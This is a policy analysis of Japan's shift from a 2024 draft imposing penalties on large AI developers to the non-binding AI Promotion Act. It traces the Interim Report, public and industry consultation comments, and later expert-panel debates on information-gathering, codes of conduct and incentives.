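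The report then compared hard and soft law. Penalties allow the state to compel a company, but a law with penalties needs precise wording, takes time to prepare and may hold back the industry. Guidelines can be changed quickly, but they depend on companies' willingness to follow them. The two bodies also saw a middle course, a statute that sets out what companies should do but attaches no penalty. They believed such a statute would by itself have some effect on companies in Japan and abroad.

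They then argued that Japanese companies are generally thought to take legal compliance seriously, so a new rule might make them more hesitant than necessary about research and new services. They gave no evidence of how large this effect would be. In the same report, the two bodies noted that foreign companies supplied much of the generative AI used in Japan, and a rule for the largest models would have applied mainly to those companies. Excessive caution among Japanese companies is therefore a better argument against a broad law than against the narrow one the February group had proposed.

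This comparison led to the test for legislation, which was that the law should regulate only what companies could not be expected to deal with voluntarily. The two bodies added that ministries should use existing statutes first. Any new rule should protect only those rights and interests that truly needed it, make clear what it covered, avoid favouring one technology over another, and be manageable for small companies.

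The report sets no standard by which a legislator could tell when voluntary effort had failed, and leaves the question for further investigation. It recommends that the government consider whether AI likely to endanger life, property, public safety or national security needs rules in proportion to the danger. To do so, the government would have to find out which kinds of model cause a risk, which of their properties are responsible and whom they affect.

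The two bodies were sceptical about identifying advanced models by size. They noted that other countries used thresholds such as training computation or the number of users, but that some new models performed well without being especially large. They concluded that more thought was needed about which features should count. This is a fair objection to a fixed threshold, but a weaker reason for having no separate class of developers, since the February group had left its measure of scale open and had also wanted to consider a model's purpose.

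Information was the only area where the test led to a new law. The government needed to know how companies developed and used AI, and to establish the facts when AI seriously violated people's rights or was likely to. It could then guide and advise those involved and inform the public. Models that many people used every day deserved particular attention. The two bodies reasoned that none of this would work without companies' help, so legislation should enable the government to ask both Japanese and foreign companies for it.

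The study group proposed no penalty for refusing to cooperate. It believed that a statute has some force without one, although a company with something to hide is the least likely to cooperate on that basis. The group was at least as concerned about officials asking for too much, and said the government should not use its position arbitrarily or make unpredictable demands. It also said that developers, providers and users should share only truly necessary information with each other, especially at the research stage, when nobody was yet using the system and much of the information was secret. The 2024 draft, by contrast, would have covered one danger before release, the theft of unreleased weights.

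The report made no specific proposal for the gravest dangers. It asked the ministries concerned to consider further measures against the use of AI to develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, or to carry out cyberattacks. If new risks emerged that existing arrangements could not handle, the report recommended that the government first clarify how those arrangements applied, and then consider revising them or creating new ones. The overview page advised more generally that the government should carry out the recommended policies and then continue to study legislation for future risks.

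The changes over the year look like this:

| | 2024 draft | April 2024 white paper | Interim Report |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Companies** | Developers that the state designates by the scale and purpose of their models | Criteria left to the government, for models with extremely large risks | No separate class of developers |
| **Safety measures** | Seven legal duties, with detailed standards from industry | Minimum necessary legal duties on safety and transparency | Government guidelines, which companies follow voluntarily |
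| **Information** | Regular reports, demands for information and inspections | Left open | Legal basis for asking companies to cooperate |
| **Penalties** | Surcharges and criminal penalties | Only in the annex | None |

The Interim Report's history of Japanese policy lists the government's own papers and strategies since May 2023 but leaves out the white paper and the February draft. The report therefore never explains why the two bodies preferred their own solution to the one the ruling party had recommended as a starting point.

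### The public consultation and the final text

The government held a four-week public consultation between the December draft and the final report. The Cabinet Office (内閣府) counted 4,557 comments: 4,217 from 1,868 individuals and 340 from 38 companies and other organisations.

Many individuals thought that existing laws and guidelines were not enough and wanted regulation with penalties. They asked for compulsory disclosure of training data, for watermarks or similar measures against deepfakes, and for the government to include owners of works used in training among the members or witnesses. The organisations mostly worried that surveys and certification would become too demanding, and asked for clear definitions and consistency with foreign rules.

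The numbers do not measure public support for the 2024 draft. People who write to the government about AI are not typical of the population, and many respondents were thinking of copyright and fake images, which the draft's seven duties hardly touched. A KPMG survey cited in the Interim Report is a somewhat better guide to general opinion, since it covered about 1,000 people in each of 17 countries. In Japan, 77 per cent said that AI needed regulation, and only 13 per cent thought that existing rules made it safe to use, the lowest share of any country in the survey. Even these answers do not show what people would think of special duties for a handful of developers.

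The consultation led to many changes in the text but did not change the policy. At the meeting on 4 February, the secretariat told members that the amendments did not alter the substance, according to the Cabinet Office (内閣府) minutes. In the clearest example, the secretariat responded to individuals who wanted penalties by adding the three criminal cases, to show that existing law already applied, and by describing in more detail what the future voluntary guidelines might contain. Under the guidelines, developers might take steps to reduce inappropriate output and disclose the main features and risks of their AI. The guidelines might also support suitable transparency about training data.

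The December draft listed no relevant statute for two of its risks: harmful interaction between people and AI, and loss of control over artificial general intelligence (AGI), a possible future AI able to do many kinds of task as well as a human. After an individual suggested it, the secretariat added the Basic Act on Suicide Prevention to the first. Loss of control was then the only risk in the table with no law listed, and neither of the two bodies proposed one.

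The AI Governance Association, an industry body, found a reference to laws "without regulation" unclear. The final version refers to laws without penalties, which describes the chosen approach more precisely. The secretariat also had to update the account of American policy because Trump had repealed Biden's executive order, one of the precedents for collecting information from the developers of very large models.

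Other additions were a note that some countries require companies to label AI-generated content and a passage on the importance of retraining workers. The advice to keep studying legislation was already on the overview page of the December draft from the Cabinet Office (内閣府), so it was not a concession to the public.

The members approved the final text without objection, but some had reservations about how it would work. One said that the state's duty to protect lives, property and rights could outweigh innovation in the short term. Another wanted the government's new coordinating body to have specialist staff, a budget and the power to gather information quickly, and wanted independent audits of decisions it could not make public. Minoru Kiuchi, the minister for science and technology policy, closed the meeting by saying he aimed to submit a bill in the current Diet session.

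## The case for promotion first, from government and industry

The government presented the AI bill it sent to the Diet in February 2025 mainly as a remedy for Japan's weakness in AI. In a one-page summary, the Cabinet Office (内閣府) said that Japan was behind in developing and using AI and that many Japanese people were worried about the technology. Officials concluded that Japan needed a new law, in addition to the criminal code and industry-specific laws, to promote innovation while dealing with the risks. They also compared Japan with several other countries.

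| | Japan | United States | China | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private investment in AI, 2023 | $0.7 billion | $67.2 billion | $7.8 billion | – |
| Individuals who use generative AI | 9% | 46% | 56% | 35% |
| Companies that use generative AI in their work | 47% | 85% | 84% | 73% |
| People who think current rules make AI safe to use | 13% | 30% | 74% | 39% |
| People who think AI needs regulation | 77% | 67% | 56% | 65% |

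The investment figures come from Stanford University's AI Index, which ranked Japan twelfth. The figures on use come from a survey by the internal affairs ministry, and the figures on rules come from the KPMG survey that the Interim Report had also cited.

### Why the government wanted to promote AI first

Private investors put almost a hundred times as much money into AI in the United States as in Japan in 2023, although the American economy was less than seven times as large. Japan also trailed in patents and in the number of models it had developed. The Cabinet Office (内閣府) explained its concerns to the Cabinet Legislation Bureau in a January 2025 paper, which a Japanese lawyer has since posted online. Officials feared for the country's competitiveness and security. They wanted Japan to keep the ability to develop AI at home because armed forces can use the same technology as civilians.

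The officials also stressed how quickly AI research reaches the public. In most fields, research, development and use happen in sequence, but in AI they happen at the same time. A breakthrough in research on language models had led almost at once to the mass use of generative AI. The officials concluded that Japan needed one plan and one headquarters to cover all three. This speed is also a reason for caution about detailed rules, since companies may have moved to a different design before a safety standard takes effect. But the officials admitted that such rapid use could bring unexpected risks and that international norms were lagging behind.

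The government also relied on the study group's argument that existing law already punished much of the harm people could do with AI.

Together, these points make a serious argument for waiting. The government did not know which models would prove dangerous or which safeguards would work. If it imposed detailed duties too early, it might burden companies without preventing the harm that eventually occurred. Losing the industry would also be harder to reverse than regulating a year late. By waiting, the government could encourage companies to develop AI, learn from what went wrong, and legislate once it knew what to require.

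This argument assumes that Japan can recover from the first serious accident, and that companies will tell the government what it needs to know even without a penalty for refusing. It is therefore weakest for a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, because nobody would want to wait for a serious accident to learn from.

In line with the officials' aim, the Cabinet Office modelled its bill on a 2014 law that promotes medical research and the health industry, and cited the basic laws on space, the oceans and intellectual property. The February group had instead borrowed from the law on digital platforms. The officials also noted that large American companies kept much of their basic research secret, and took this as a reason for Japan to fund its own research. The February group had seen foreign companies' secrecy as a reason to demand information.

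The government funded its policy of promoting AI. The figures here come from Shoji Watanabe's *AIの現状と課題* (2025), a set of slides that combines government material with personal views. The initial AI budget rose from about ¥118 billion in the 2024 financial year to ¥197 billion in 2025, and in November 2024 the government decided to provide more than ¥10 trillion in public support for AI and semiconductors by the 2030 financial year. In the 2025 budget and the preceding supplementary budget, programmes to speed up innovation received about ¥308 billion and programmes for safe and secure AI about ¥19 billion.

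Watanabe attributes Japan's slow AI development to causes such as low investment, a shortage of specialists and training data, the Japanese language, and Japanese caution. Regulation is not on the list, and developers of large models in Japan had no binding duties that could have held them back. The lag is a good reason to invest, but it does not show how much a few safety duties would slow developers down.

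### What the survey figures can support

The government used the public's worries about AI to connect safety with growth. In the January paper, officials argued that crime, leaks and copyright infringement made people anxious about AI, and that this was a major reason so few Japanese used it.

They cited two more surveys from 2024. In one, more than half of the people who did not want to use AI in future, or thought they could not, gave as a reason their doubts about things such as accuracy, safety or privacy. In the other, about 80 per cent of people who had used AI were more hopeful than anxious about its spread, while about 70 per cent of those who had never used it were more anxious than hopeful.

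On this reasoning, a law that reassures people also promotes AI, because more people will try AI if the state publishes guidelines, investigates abuses and teaches them how to use it safely. Supporters of the bill to promote AI therefore cited a survey in which 77 per cent wanted regulation.

The survey supports the case for some kind of law, but not the case for leaving out penalties. People who want regulation might well find a compulsory rule more reassuring than a guideline. To justify leaving penalties out, the government also had to argue either that voluntary measures would reassure people just as well or that penalties would do too much damage to innovation. The Interim Report had made the second argument, but without evidence.

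The surveys are also weak evidence that worry keeps people from using AI. People who like the idea of AI are more likely to try it, so users would be more hopeful than non-users even if using it changed nobody's mind. In the government's comparison, Americans had less confidence in their rules than Germans but used generative AI more. The officials also said use was low because many Japanese did not know what AI was good for. If that is the main obstacle, education would help, and the choice between guidelines and penalties would make little difference.

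The 13 per cent figure is awkward for the government's argument that existing laws already dealt with most of the harm. Both could be true if people did not know the law, and the officials did describe some of the public's concern as vague. KPMG also published its survey in 2023, before the government issued the AI Guidelines for Business, so the respondents could not have taken the guidelines into account.

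### What the Act asks of developers

The Act has 28 articles in four chapters, which cover general provisions, basic measures, the AI Basic Plan and the AI Strategy Headquarters. In *Understanding Japan's AI Promotion Act*, the think tank Future of Privacy Forum describes it as a "fundamental law", or basic law, without detailed rules for companies. Four provisions matter most to developers.

| Provision | Who has to act | What they have to do |
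|---|---|---|
| Article 7 | Businesses that develop, provide or use AI products and services | Cooperate with the measures of national and local government |
| Article 13 | The state | Issue guidelines in keeping with international norms |
| Article 16 | The state | Gather information, analyse cases of harm, and give guidance and advice |
| Review clause | The government | Review the law and take further measures if necessary |

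Only Article 7 places a duty on companies. It covers anyone who wants to develop or provide a product or service that uses AI, or to use AI in business, so it applies to both OpenAI and a shop with a chatbot. These businesses "shall cooperate" with the government's measures, according to the English *Outline of the Act on Promotion of Research and Development* on Japanese Law Translation, the government's website of translated laws.

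The Cabinet Office's January draft requires universities, other research bodies and ordinary citizens only to try to cooperate. The officials justified the firmer duty on businesses by saying that businesses help bring research into everyday life, and did not mention dangerous models. A laboratory that trained a very large model without planning to build a product on it would probably count as a research body and have only the weaker duty.

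The officials mainly had the Hiroshima AI Process in mind for the guidelines in Article 13. They reasoned that because its norms did not require governments to compel anyone, Japan could respond with non-binding guidelines. This shows that Japan was free to choose such guidelines but doesn't establish that they were the better choice. The February group had started from the same norms but asked how to make companies follow them.

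Under Article 16, the state analyses cases in which someone has developed or used AI for an improper purpose or by improper methods and infringed people's rights. It also considers countermeasures and advises businesses. The article allows "other necessary measures" too, and the officials gave the Legislation Bureau the examples of warnings to the public, policies to promote AI and reviews of existing rules. These are milder than the reserve power to give orders that the phrase could suggest.

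The officials accepted that development itself could be improper. One of their examples was a developer who trains a model on data about writing computer viruses so that people without expertise can produce them. Another was a developer who knowingly trains on pirate websites and does nothing to prevent the model from imitating the copied works. Both developers are at fault from the start, but the 2024 draft's duty to test models would also have applied to a respectable company whose general-purpose model turned out to have a dangerous ability that nobody had intended.

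In January, the officials explained that under the review clause the government would consider further measures, including legislation, if a risk that was not yet apparent emerged or seemed likely to. They based the clause on one in the Food Safety Basic Act of 2003 and proposed no date for a review. The clause did not rule out penalties. Merve Hickok, president of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, said that Japan might introduce them depending on how far companies adopted AI and cooperated, according to *Japan's unusual approach to AI policy*, an article on the news site Transformer.

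Suppose Japanese officials ask Corvane, the fictional Toronto company, whether anyone outside it has tested its model. Corvane has a legal duty to cooperate. One member of the public pointed out during the consultation that a government request may carry some weight in practice even without a penalty. If Corvane does not answer, the officials can give it guidance and inform the public, but the Act does not allow them to fine it or inspect its premises.

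Publicity can be effective. Transformer describes how a student in Japan released an app that claimed to recognise autism from photographs, and public criticism forced its removal. However, people could see and judge the app, which would be much harder to do with a test that a company had left out in private.

### The bill in the Diet

Prime Minister Ishiba had described a somewhat stronger law before the bill reached the Diet. Early in 2025, legislators pointed out that DeepSeek's model described the Senkaku Islands, which both Japan and China claim, as Chinese territory. According to Habuka, Ishiba replied that the government was speeding up work on a law under which it would first give administrative guidance, then take stronger measures if guidance was not enough. The Act provides for guidance, but to impose stronger measures on a company, the government would have to use another statute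 or seek new legislation from the Diet.

Both houses attached non-binding supplementary resolutions on how the government should apply the law. On 24 April 2025, the lower house's Cabinet Committee asked the government to promote research on alignment, meaning methods of making AI act in line with human ethics, values and goals. It also asked the government to take full account of AI's benefits in the Basic Plan and the guidelines, rather than only minimising the risks. The upper house made the same two requests.

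The request on alignment came closest to the concerns behind the 2024 draft, but it was for state support for research, not for duties on developers. The lower house committee was more specific about sexual deepfakes, particularly of children. It called for strict enforcement of existing laws, firmer requests to websites to remove illegal material, and a study of more effective measures. It also wanted Japan to develop its own generative AI services, because foreign companies supplied most of those in use.

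### Why the government changed course

In an analysis published by CSIS in February 2025, Hiroki Habuka, a fellow there, gives several reasons for the change between early 2024 and the bill. AI risks are complex, and experts still have limited ability to assess the safety of advanced models. In October 2024 the LDP lost its majority, which made ambitious legislation difficult. Abroad, Trump's repeal of Biden's executive order set what Habuka calls "a clear and early precedent", and European leaders were reconsidering their own rules. He cites Mario Draghi's report on European competitiveness, the European Commission's plans for simpler and lighter regulation, and a promise by its president, Ursula von der Leyen, to reduce bureaucracy.

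Officials were working on a bill to promote AI several weeks before the study group discussed its draft report on 26 December 2024, and this timing makes some of these reasons more convincing than others. The Cabinet Office (内閣府) was already explaining the bill to the Legislation Bureau in November. The contents page has headings for general provisions, basic measures, a strategy and a headquarters, but none for penalties or for duties on developers of large models. In the December version, the Cabinet Office set out the bill's principles, starting with Japan's ability to develop AI and the competitiveness of its industry.

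Trump repealed Biden's order on 20 January 2025, so the repeal cannot have led the officials to choose this kind of bill. They may have expected the repeal, since Trump had promised it and had won the election on 5 November 2024, but that is an inference.

The most direct evidence of an influence on the bill is a speech Ishiba gave to the Diet on 4 October 2024, before either election. He promised to make it easier to develop and use AI in Japan and to strengthen the government's central direction of AI policy. The officials quoted this speech to the Legislation Bureau to explain why the law should create a headquarters. Kishida's August principles had taken a similar approach, and the website Japan Up Close (2024) described them as friendly to innovation and business. These statements explain why the bill promoted AI, but not why the government left out the duties for large developers, which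 the LDP's project team had considered compatible with promotion.

The government's loss of its majority is a plausible reason for choosing a mild law over a strict one, but no document supports it. A minority government needs opposition votes to pass any bill, and whether a mild or a strict law would win them more easily depends on what the opposition wants.

South Korea's National Assembly passed an AI law on 26 December 2024, the same day that Japan's AI Strategy Council approved its draft report. According to Watanabe, the Korean law requires AI businesses to assess and monitor risks, and foreign ones to appoint a representative in the country. Businesses that break the rules on notifying users, appointing a representative or supplying material to investigators face a fine of 30 million won, about $20,000. The change of mood in America and Europe made a light approach easier for Japan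 to defend, but South Korea, a neighbour with similar ambitions, chose binding rules.

Habuka found Japan's approach reasonable because he thought AI mostly amplified existing risks and did not create fundamentally new ones. In CSIS's *Japan's Agile AI Governance in Action* (October 2025), he still described Japan's policy as broad promotion combined with existing laws, which the government would update as necessary. If he is right about the risks, existing law is a sensible place to start. But a large enough increase in an existing risk can make a law inadequate. The police can investigate people who write computer viruses while few have the skill, but would struggle if anyone could produce one by asking a model.

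Habuka also saw a weakness in voluntary requests for information, because a company that cooperates may face criticism for what it reveals while one that refuses escapes scrutiny. He wanted the government to use the information to collect good practice, not to find fault, and to limit who could see the sensitive parts. A power to compel answers would deal more directly with companies that refuse, although companies might then tell officials only what they had to.

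### BSA's objections to the 2024 draft

In April 2024 BSA, whose members then included Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and IBM, sent the LDP's project team its comments on the February draft. BSA supported the draft's aims and offered to help work out the details of co-regulation. It objected to particular duties and to the choice of companies they would apply to.

BSA wanted the law to focus on risky uses of AI. It objected to the draft's phrase "high-risk areas" because the phrase might also cover harmless uses in the same field. A hospital, for example, could use AI to schedule appointments or to decide who qualified for a treatment, and BSA considered only the second use risky. It also thought that duties on foundation model developers might not be enough, because the company that uses a system knows things about its effects that the developer does not.

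This is a good argument about decisions on medical treatment, jobs or loans, where the harm depends on how a customer uses the system. It is less convincing for cyberattacks and biological weapons, which the American commitments behind the draft singled out for testing. A criminal who uses a model to plan an attack will not assess the risks to the victims, so the developer is better placed to take precautions.

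BSA's second concern was outside testing. It argued that a company's own staff could test a model if they were independent of the team that built it, and that this would avoid exposing trade secrets or security weaknesses. It also opposed compulsory audits because there were few agreed standards and two auditors might judge the same system by different measures.

The lack of standards was a problem, but the draft partly addressed it by letting companies and industry associations write their own. Internal testing can find many faults, but it is less useful to a government that doubts whether it can trust the company. The February group had drawn up its proposal with that situation in mind.

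BSA also wanted officials to explain why they needed a piece of information and to keep the answers confidential. Both requests seem compatible with the draft. BSA also asked that developers be allowed to withhold trade secrets. This could have defeated the reporting duty, because how a company trains and tests a model is often a trade secret.

### What companies told the government in 2025

Companies and associations could comment again in January 2025, when the government consulted the public on the study group's draft report. About three quarters of the 38 organisations that responded were Japanese, and the rest were foreign companies or their Japanese subsidiaries. In the comments that the Cabinet Office (内閣府) published with its replies, few organisations opposed every binding rule.

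The Japan Association of New Economy, a business federation, was among the clearest opponents of penalties, which it thought would discourage research and innovation. It preferred legal duties without penalties. It also recommended that Japan rely mainly on soft law and keep hard law to a minimum. The Cabinet Office said it would revise the text in response to this recommendation and a similar one from the software company Salesforce.

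The objections to the Interim Report also apply here. A duty without a penalty depends on companies' willingness to comply, and the concern about harming innovation is a weaker argument against a law that covers only a few large developers.

Microsoft strongly supported voluntary guidelines, and Google approved of building on existing law. Google also asked officials to follow the G7's work rather than invent a Japanese format for collecting information. Microsoft wanted any duty to report accidents to exclude near misses and potential accidents. That would spare companies a lot of paperwork, but officials would hear of some dangers only after they had caused harm. Amazon urged caution about requiring companies to disclose training data or explain how their AI reaches its results.

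Other companies accepted compulsion in serious cases. Yayoi, which makes accounting software, did not object to investigative powers as long as officials used compulsion only where AI seriously affected people's lives, health or property. The technology company NTT Data wanted most government requests to be voluntary, with an exception for serious violations of people's rights. It also thought the law could usefully require developers to give certain information to companies that build services on their models.

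JEITA, which represents the electronics and information technology industries, generally wanted Japan to rely on existing law. If the government did consider a new law, JEITA wanted it to focus on the two risks for which the draft report listed no statute: harmful interaction between people and AI, and loss of control over artificial general intelligence. JEITA was thus more willing than the study group to name an extreme risk as a subject for legislation.

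Several Japanese organisations were more concerned about unequal rules than about strict ones. The telecoms company SoftBank feared that some foreign companies would risk a penalty for the sake of profit, and that this could drive Japanese AI companies out of the market. SoftBank and Fujitsu both wanted the same rules for Japanese and foreign companies. JEITA suggested applying a new law to companies abroad in the same way as Japan's privacy law. It also rejected the draft report's reliance on Japanese companies' habit of obeying the law, and said that many foreign companies had higher ethical standards than Japanese ones.

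SoftBank's argument complicates the government's case about competition. If foreign companies can ignore voluntary rules more easily than Japanese companies can, soft law puts Japanese companies at a disadvantage. But the argument supports a penalty only if Japan can enforce it against foreign companies, because otherwise a binding law would create the same disadvantage.

The organisations disagreed about which models a law should cover. Google, the electronics company NEC and the AI Governance Association doubted that size was a good guide to risk. JEITA preferred the measures used in other countries, such as training computation. Salesforce accepted computation as an important factor but not the only one, and expected the European threshold of 10²⁵ operations to change. Meta, which publishes the weights of some of its models, asked Japan to justify any criterion that other countries did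 not use, because an unusual test would make the law harder to predict.

The cost of compliance was another common concern. The start-up ikura warned that heavy reporting could exhaust a small company's resources, an objection the 2024 draft had addressed by exempting developers of smaller models. SoftBank said that developers, including large ones, might have to repeat the long process of training a model if the rules changed afterwards. It suggested letting them add filters to existing models instead. AiCAN, another company that responded, warned that exempting existing systems could create a loophole. A law could address both concerns by requiring safeguards for existing models but not retraining.

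The Cabinet Office answered few of these arguments in detail. It told most organisations that it had noted their opinion and expected it to inform future policy, whether they had asked for stricter rules on foreign companies or fewer demands on everyone.

Industry continued to object to vague or excessive requirements after the Act took effect, even where the government proposed no penalties. In November 2025, the Japan Association of New Economy responded to the government's outline of the Article 13 guidelines. It warned in *Submission of Comments* (2025) that transparency measures could become excessive regulation, and complained that the government had allowed only about a week for comments. It also found the request for "consideration" towards people with an interest in the data too vague, and suggested telling companies to provide information within a reasonable scope.

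In the same submission, the federation told the government that Japan could not realistically compete with other countries in every area of basic AI technology. It wanted Japan to combine AI with its strengths in manufacturing and robotics. If Japanese companies follow that advice, few will train models large enough to be covered by a law like the 2024 draft, while guidelines for every business will affect nearly all of them.

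## Scholars, lawyers and safety officials on whether binding rules should follow

The expert panel first met less than three weeks after the AI Promotion Act took full effect. The government wanted advice on the AI Basic Plan and the Article 13 guidelines from its members, who include academics, lawyers, company executives and the director of J-AISI. The Cabinet Office published summaries of the first four meetings, held from September 2025 to April 2026, and of the sixth, held in June. In those minutes, no member asks for the fines and criminal penalties of the 2024 draft or rules out further legislation. Members disagreed about what should come first: a more specific code for large developers, better information, clearer evidence of a new danger, or rewards for companies that manage risks well.

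### A code for the largest developers

Naoto Ikegai, who co-wrote the 2024 draft, came closest to asking for duties on frontier developers. According to the Cabinet Office (内閣府), he said at the first meeting that Japan needed a specific code of conduct for foundation model developers meeting certain conditions. He suggested drawing on the Hiroshima AI Process and the EU's code of practice. In November 2025 he added that the providers with the greatest effect on people's lives needed more detailed guidance and a way to report their progress.

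Ikegai worried that the government would publish guidelines and never find out whether anyone followed them. He also assumed that a few companies matter far more than the rest, so guidance written for every business would be too general for them. Miho Naganuma, a panel member from the electronics company NEC, made the main counter-argument in November. She said duties found only in Japan would raise costs for companies that operate internationally, and she wanted simple guidelines in line with those abroad. Ikegai's proposal partly met this objection because it would base the code on international texts.

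Companies choose whether to sign the EU's code, but signing helps them show that they meet binding duties in the AI Act, whereas a Japanese code under Article 13 would have had no such duties behind it. At a meeting in December 2025, Ikegai proposed linking the guidelines to government procurement and to Article 16. Ministries could then prefer suppliers that followed the code. The Digital Agency, which was revising its procurement guidelines, told the meeting that it would take the members' points about procurement into account. Such a preference could influence only companies that were unwilling to go without government contracts.

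Ikegai's proposals kept much of the structure of the 2024 draft and dropped its sanctions.

| | 2024 draft | Ikegai's proposals, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| **Companies** | Developers that the state designates by scale and purpose | Foundation model developers that meet certain conditions |
| **Content** | Seven duties, with detailed standards from industry | A specific code of conduct based on international texts |
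| **Supervision** | Regular reports, a state review and inspections | Progress reports, continuous monitoring and regular discussions |
| **Pressure to comply** | Surcharges and criminal penalties | Links to procurement and Article 16 |

Atsushi Okada, the other panel member who had helped write the draft, said less about frontier models. At the first meeting, he argued that law tends to lag behind new technology and that this is not necessarily bad, because legislation suits some problems better than others. He did not say whether it suited frontier models. In November he complained that the draft guidelines concentrated too much on developers, although safety and transparency also mattered for other businesses. The guidelines were meant for everyone, so his criticism did not rule out a separate law for the largest developers, but he did not argue for one.

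None of the five sets of minutes mentions the 2024 draft. Its other three authors, Tonomura, Maruta and Koyano, are not on the panel, so the minutes cannot show whether they still support it.

### Information before duties

By April 2026, Ikegai was questioning the Act itself. According to the Cabinet Office (内閣府), he told the panel that the Act was hard law and needed continuous improvement, and that Article 16 let the government collect information only on a voluntary basis. He thought the government had to make its guidance and information-gathering more effective as AI became part of the country's infrastructure.

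Ikegai argued that Japan's economic strategy depends on having good reason to trust the technology underlying AI applications, because Japan wants to concentrate on the applications and has to work with companies at home and abroad for the technology itself. He wanted the whole government to share a system for gathering and analysing information on technology, business and foreign rules. He did not ask for a power to compel answers, though such a power would address the weakness he had identified in Article 16.

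Japan could also reduce its dependence on any one developer. Ren Ito, a co-founder of the Japanese company Sakana AI, recommended using several models side by side, and in June 2026 he argued that this would give foreign suppliers less reason to cut off Japan's access. This approach addresses the risk of losing a service well, but it does much less to prevent misuse, since a criminal needs only one model with weak safeguards.

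Naganuma replied for industry in a written opinion for the April meeting. She said companies were already improving their own procedures, and that a system that encouraged this could be effective without being a heavy burden. She wanted officials to learn from how information-sharing had developed in cybersecurity, and to avoid asking for the same material twice. At earlier meetings she had proposed giving companies credit for what she called "white" information, such as their precautions and voluntary disclosures, instead of only collecting "black" reports of accidents.

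A company has more reason to write a report if the report can improve its reputation. But if reporting depends on that incentive, the government may hear a lot from careful companies and nothing from the others. According to Infobae, the November 2026 outline acknowledges that some providers had not cooperated with the government's investigations.

Okada preferred to start with existing powers. In April he said the government should keep examining the Act while making the fullest possible use of it, including quick investigations of malicious infringements of people's rights. This order is sensible for a legislator, because officials must try the old powers before he can judge what new ones are necessary. But his example was copyright, where investigators can often compare a model's output with the original work. They would find it much harder to discover from outside that a company had skipped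 a safety test.

The members also disagreed about who should collect and analyse the information. In December Yoshihiro Kawahara, an engineering professor at the University of Tokyo, called for a specialist organisation within the government to monitor AI and act as a think tank. Akiko Murakami, the director of J-AISI, opposed creating another body when specialists were so scarce. She wanted the government to define J-AISI's role more clearly and aim to double its staff and budget.

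### Waiting for a new risk

In a non-binding resolution adopted on 27 May 2025, the day before the Act passed, the upper house's Cabinet Committee called on the government to consider regulation in proportion to any new risk that existing laws and guidelines could not easily handle. Keita Nakayama (中山敬太) of Waseda University quotes the resolution in a conference paper, *AI技術をめぐる日本の科学技術法政策の動向と本質的課題* (2025).

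Under such a trigger, the government's case for waiting ends when a set condition is met, but this works only if the government notices that it has been met. The same resolution asked officials not to demand too much information from companies and to respect their trade secrets. That protects companies from unreasonable requests, but it could delay the discovery of a new risk inside a developer's laboratory.

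The Act's review clause is broader than the resolution. It also covers international trends and social and economic change, so the government can act without first identifying a new risk. Nakayama interprets the clause as adopting risk-based regulation, but the passage he cites about risk comes from the resolution.

At the first meeting, Yuko Harayama, who heads a Tokyo support centre for the international Global Partnership on AI, said the government had to protect teenagers before any irreversible effects of AI on their development became apparent. Her reasoning applies to any irreversible harm, though she was not discussing frontier developers. Those who prefer voluntary measures can still reply, as the government did, that nobody yet knows which safeguards would work.

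In December 2025, after a public consultation had shown strong concern about safety and people's rights, Murakami said the government should start by strengthening its guidelines while also considering changes to the law. Companies and the public would get clear advice quickly, and the government would not have to start from nothing if the guidelines failed. The minutes do not record which laws she had in mind or what would count as failure. She also said in November that the purpose of J-AISI's work went beyond safety, because the ultimate aim was to strengthen Japan through innovation.

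By spring 2026, some members thought a new risk had arrived. Kunihiro Tanaka, president of the internet company Sakura Internet, told the April meeting that AI was finding and attacking unknown flaws within tens of minutes of a firmware release, too fast for people to defend against. The government's cybersecurity office warned ministries and operators of critical infrastructure on 18 May, and reported in June that misuse of AI had greatly increased the speed and scale of attacks.

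This is good evidence that a new risk has emerged, which is the first half of the resolution's condition. The minutes contain less on the second half, whether existing laws and guidelines could handle that risk. The cybersecurity office described mainly defensive measures, such as finding and repairing flaws faster and sharing information with industry. Japan can take these measures without placing a new duty on developers, but they would not stop a developer from releasing a model that makes attacks easier.

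Yosuke Okada, the chief executive of the AI company ABEJA, made the most explicit call for binding rules. In April he said that AI was approaching a point of no return, and that Japan should consider requiring that AI, instead of people, ensure safety. The minutes do not record which companies this would apply to. He presumably reasoned that people cannot check fast-moving systems quickly enough. But a law that prescribed one technical solution could become outdated, and a monitoring system might share the faults of the model it monitors.

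### Rewarding companies for good governance

Arisa Ema, a University of Tokyo scholar and former member of the AI Strategy Council, gave the clearest account of how voluntary rules might work without penalties. In November 2025 she described Japan's approach as flexible and not dependent on hard law. To make soft law effective, she wanted companies that managed AI well to benefit financially, just as some investors favour companies with good environmental and social records. In April she proposed writing this into the investment targets of Japan's AI strategy.

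If investors reward good governance, companies have a reason to keep improving after they meet the legal minimum, whereas a fixed rule gives them little reason to exceed it. But investors would need reliable information about safety, which the government lacks. They may also care little about harm to people who are neither customers nor shareholders. Incentives in Japan would probably have less effect on a developer that raises most of its money elsewhere.

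Ema thought incentives left some problems unsolved. In June she criticised the revised Basic Plan for paying too little attention to accountability, and said Japan had to avoid cases where nobody was responsible. She also wanted AI policy to address human rights, democracy and power alongside security.

Shinnosuke Fukuoka proposed several ways to make companies' governance more visible. At the first meeting, he asked the panel to discuss third-party certification and suggested covering AI in Japan's corporate governance code for listed companies. In November he added that the government could regularly publish figures such as the share of companies with an AI policy, hours of ethics training and the number of audits. In the minutes, he does not ask for special duties on frontier developers.

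Certification would give customers an independent opinion without requiring the state to inspect every company. It was also considered in the 2024 draft. Testers certifying a frontier model would have to be able to recognise a dangerous ability, and the certificate might need renewal after every major update. Fukuoka's figures would be easier to collect, but a company can hold many hours of ethics training and still release an unsafe model.

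In November Naganuma argued that the government should prefer technical safeguards to regulation where the safeguards could reduce a risk. This makes sense if regulation means banning a service that a filter could make safe. But the government would not always have to choose between them, since a law could require a developer to have effective safeguards and let the company choose the filter.

### Nakayama's criticism of the Act

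Nakayama accepts that leaving out penalties helped to protect research and competitiveness. His main criticism is that the Act gives companies too little guidance on what is legal and which precautions they should take. A cautious company that is unsure what is legal may avoid even lawful work, so the Act could hinder the innovation it was meant to promote.

Like the study group, Nakayama assumes that Japanese companies are cautious. But the group's Interim Report predicted that new rules would make them hesitate, while he thinks uncertainty may be the cause. He does not measure the effect. Shinichi Yamaguchi, a panel member who studies the information society, gave Nakayama some support in April 2026, when he said that the obstacles to companies' use of AI had shifted from a lack of staff and knowledge to vague worries about data leaks and the law.

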